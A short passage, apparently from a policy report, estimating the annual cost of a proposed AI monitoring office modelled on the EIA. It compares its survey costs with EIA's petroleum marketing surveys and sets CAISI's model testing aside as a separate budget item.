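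The monitoring office would cost an estimated $17–24 million a year, about an eighth to a sixth of EIA's budget. The surveys would be a small part of that. EIA's six petroleum marketing surveys cost $3.5 million a year in total, so three AI surveys would cost about $1.7 million at the same average, or perhaps twice that if the questions proved difficult. Most of the rest would pay for analysts, secure computer systems and management. The estimate leaves out CAISI's model testing, which would need its own budget.
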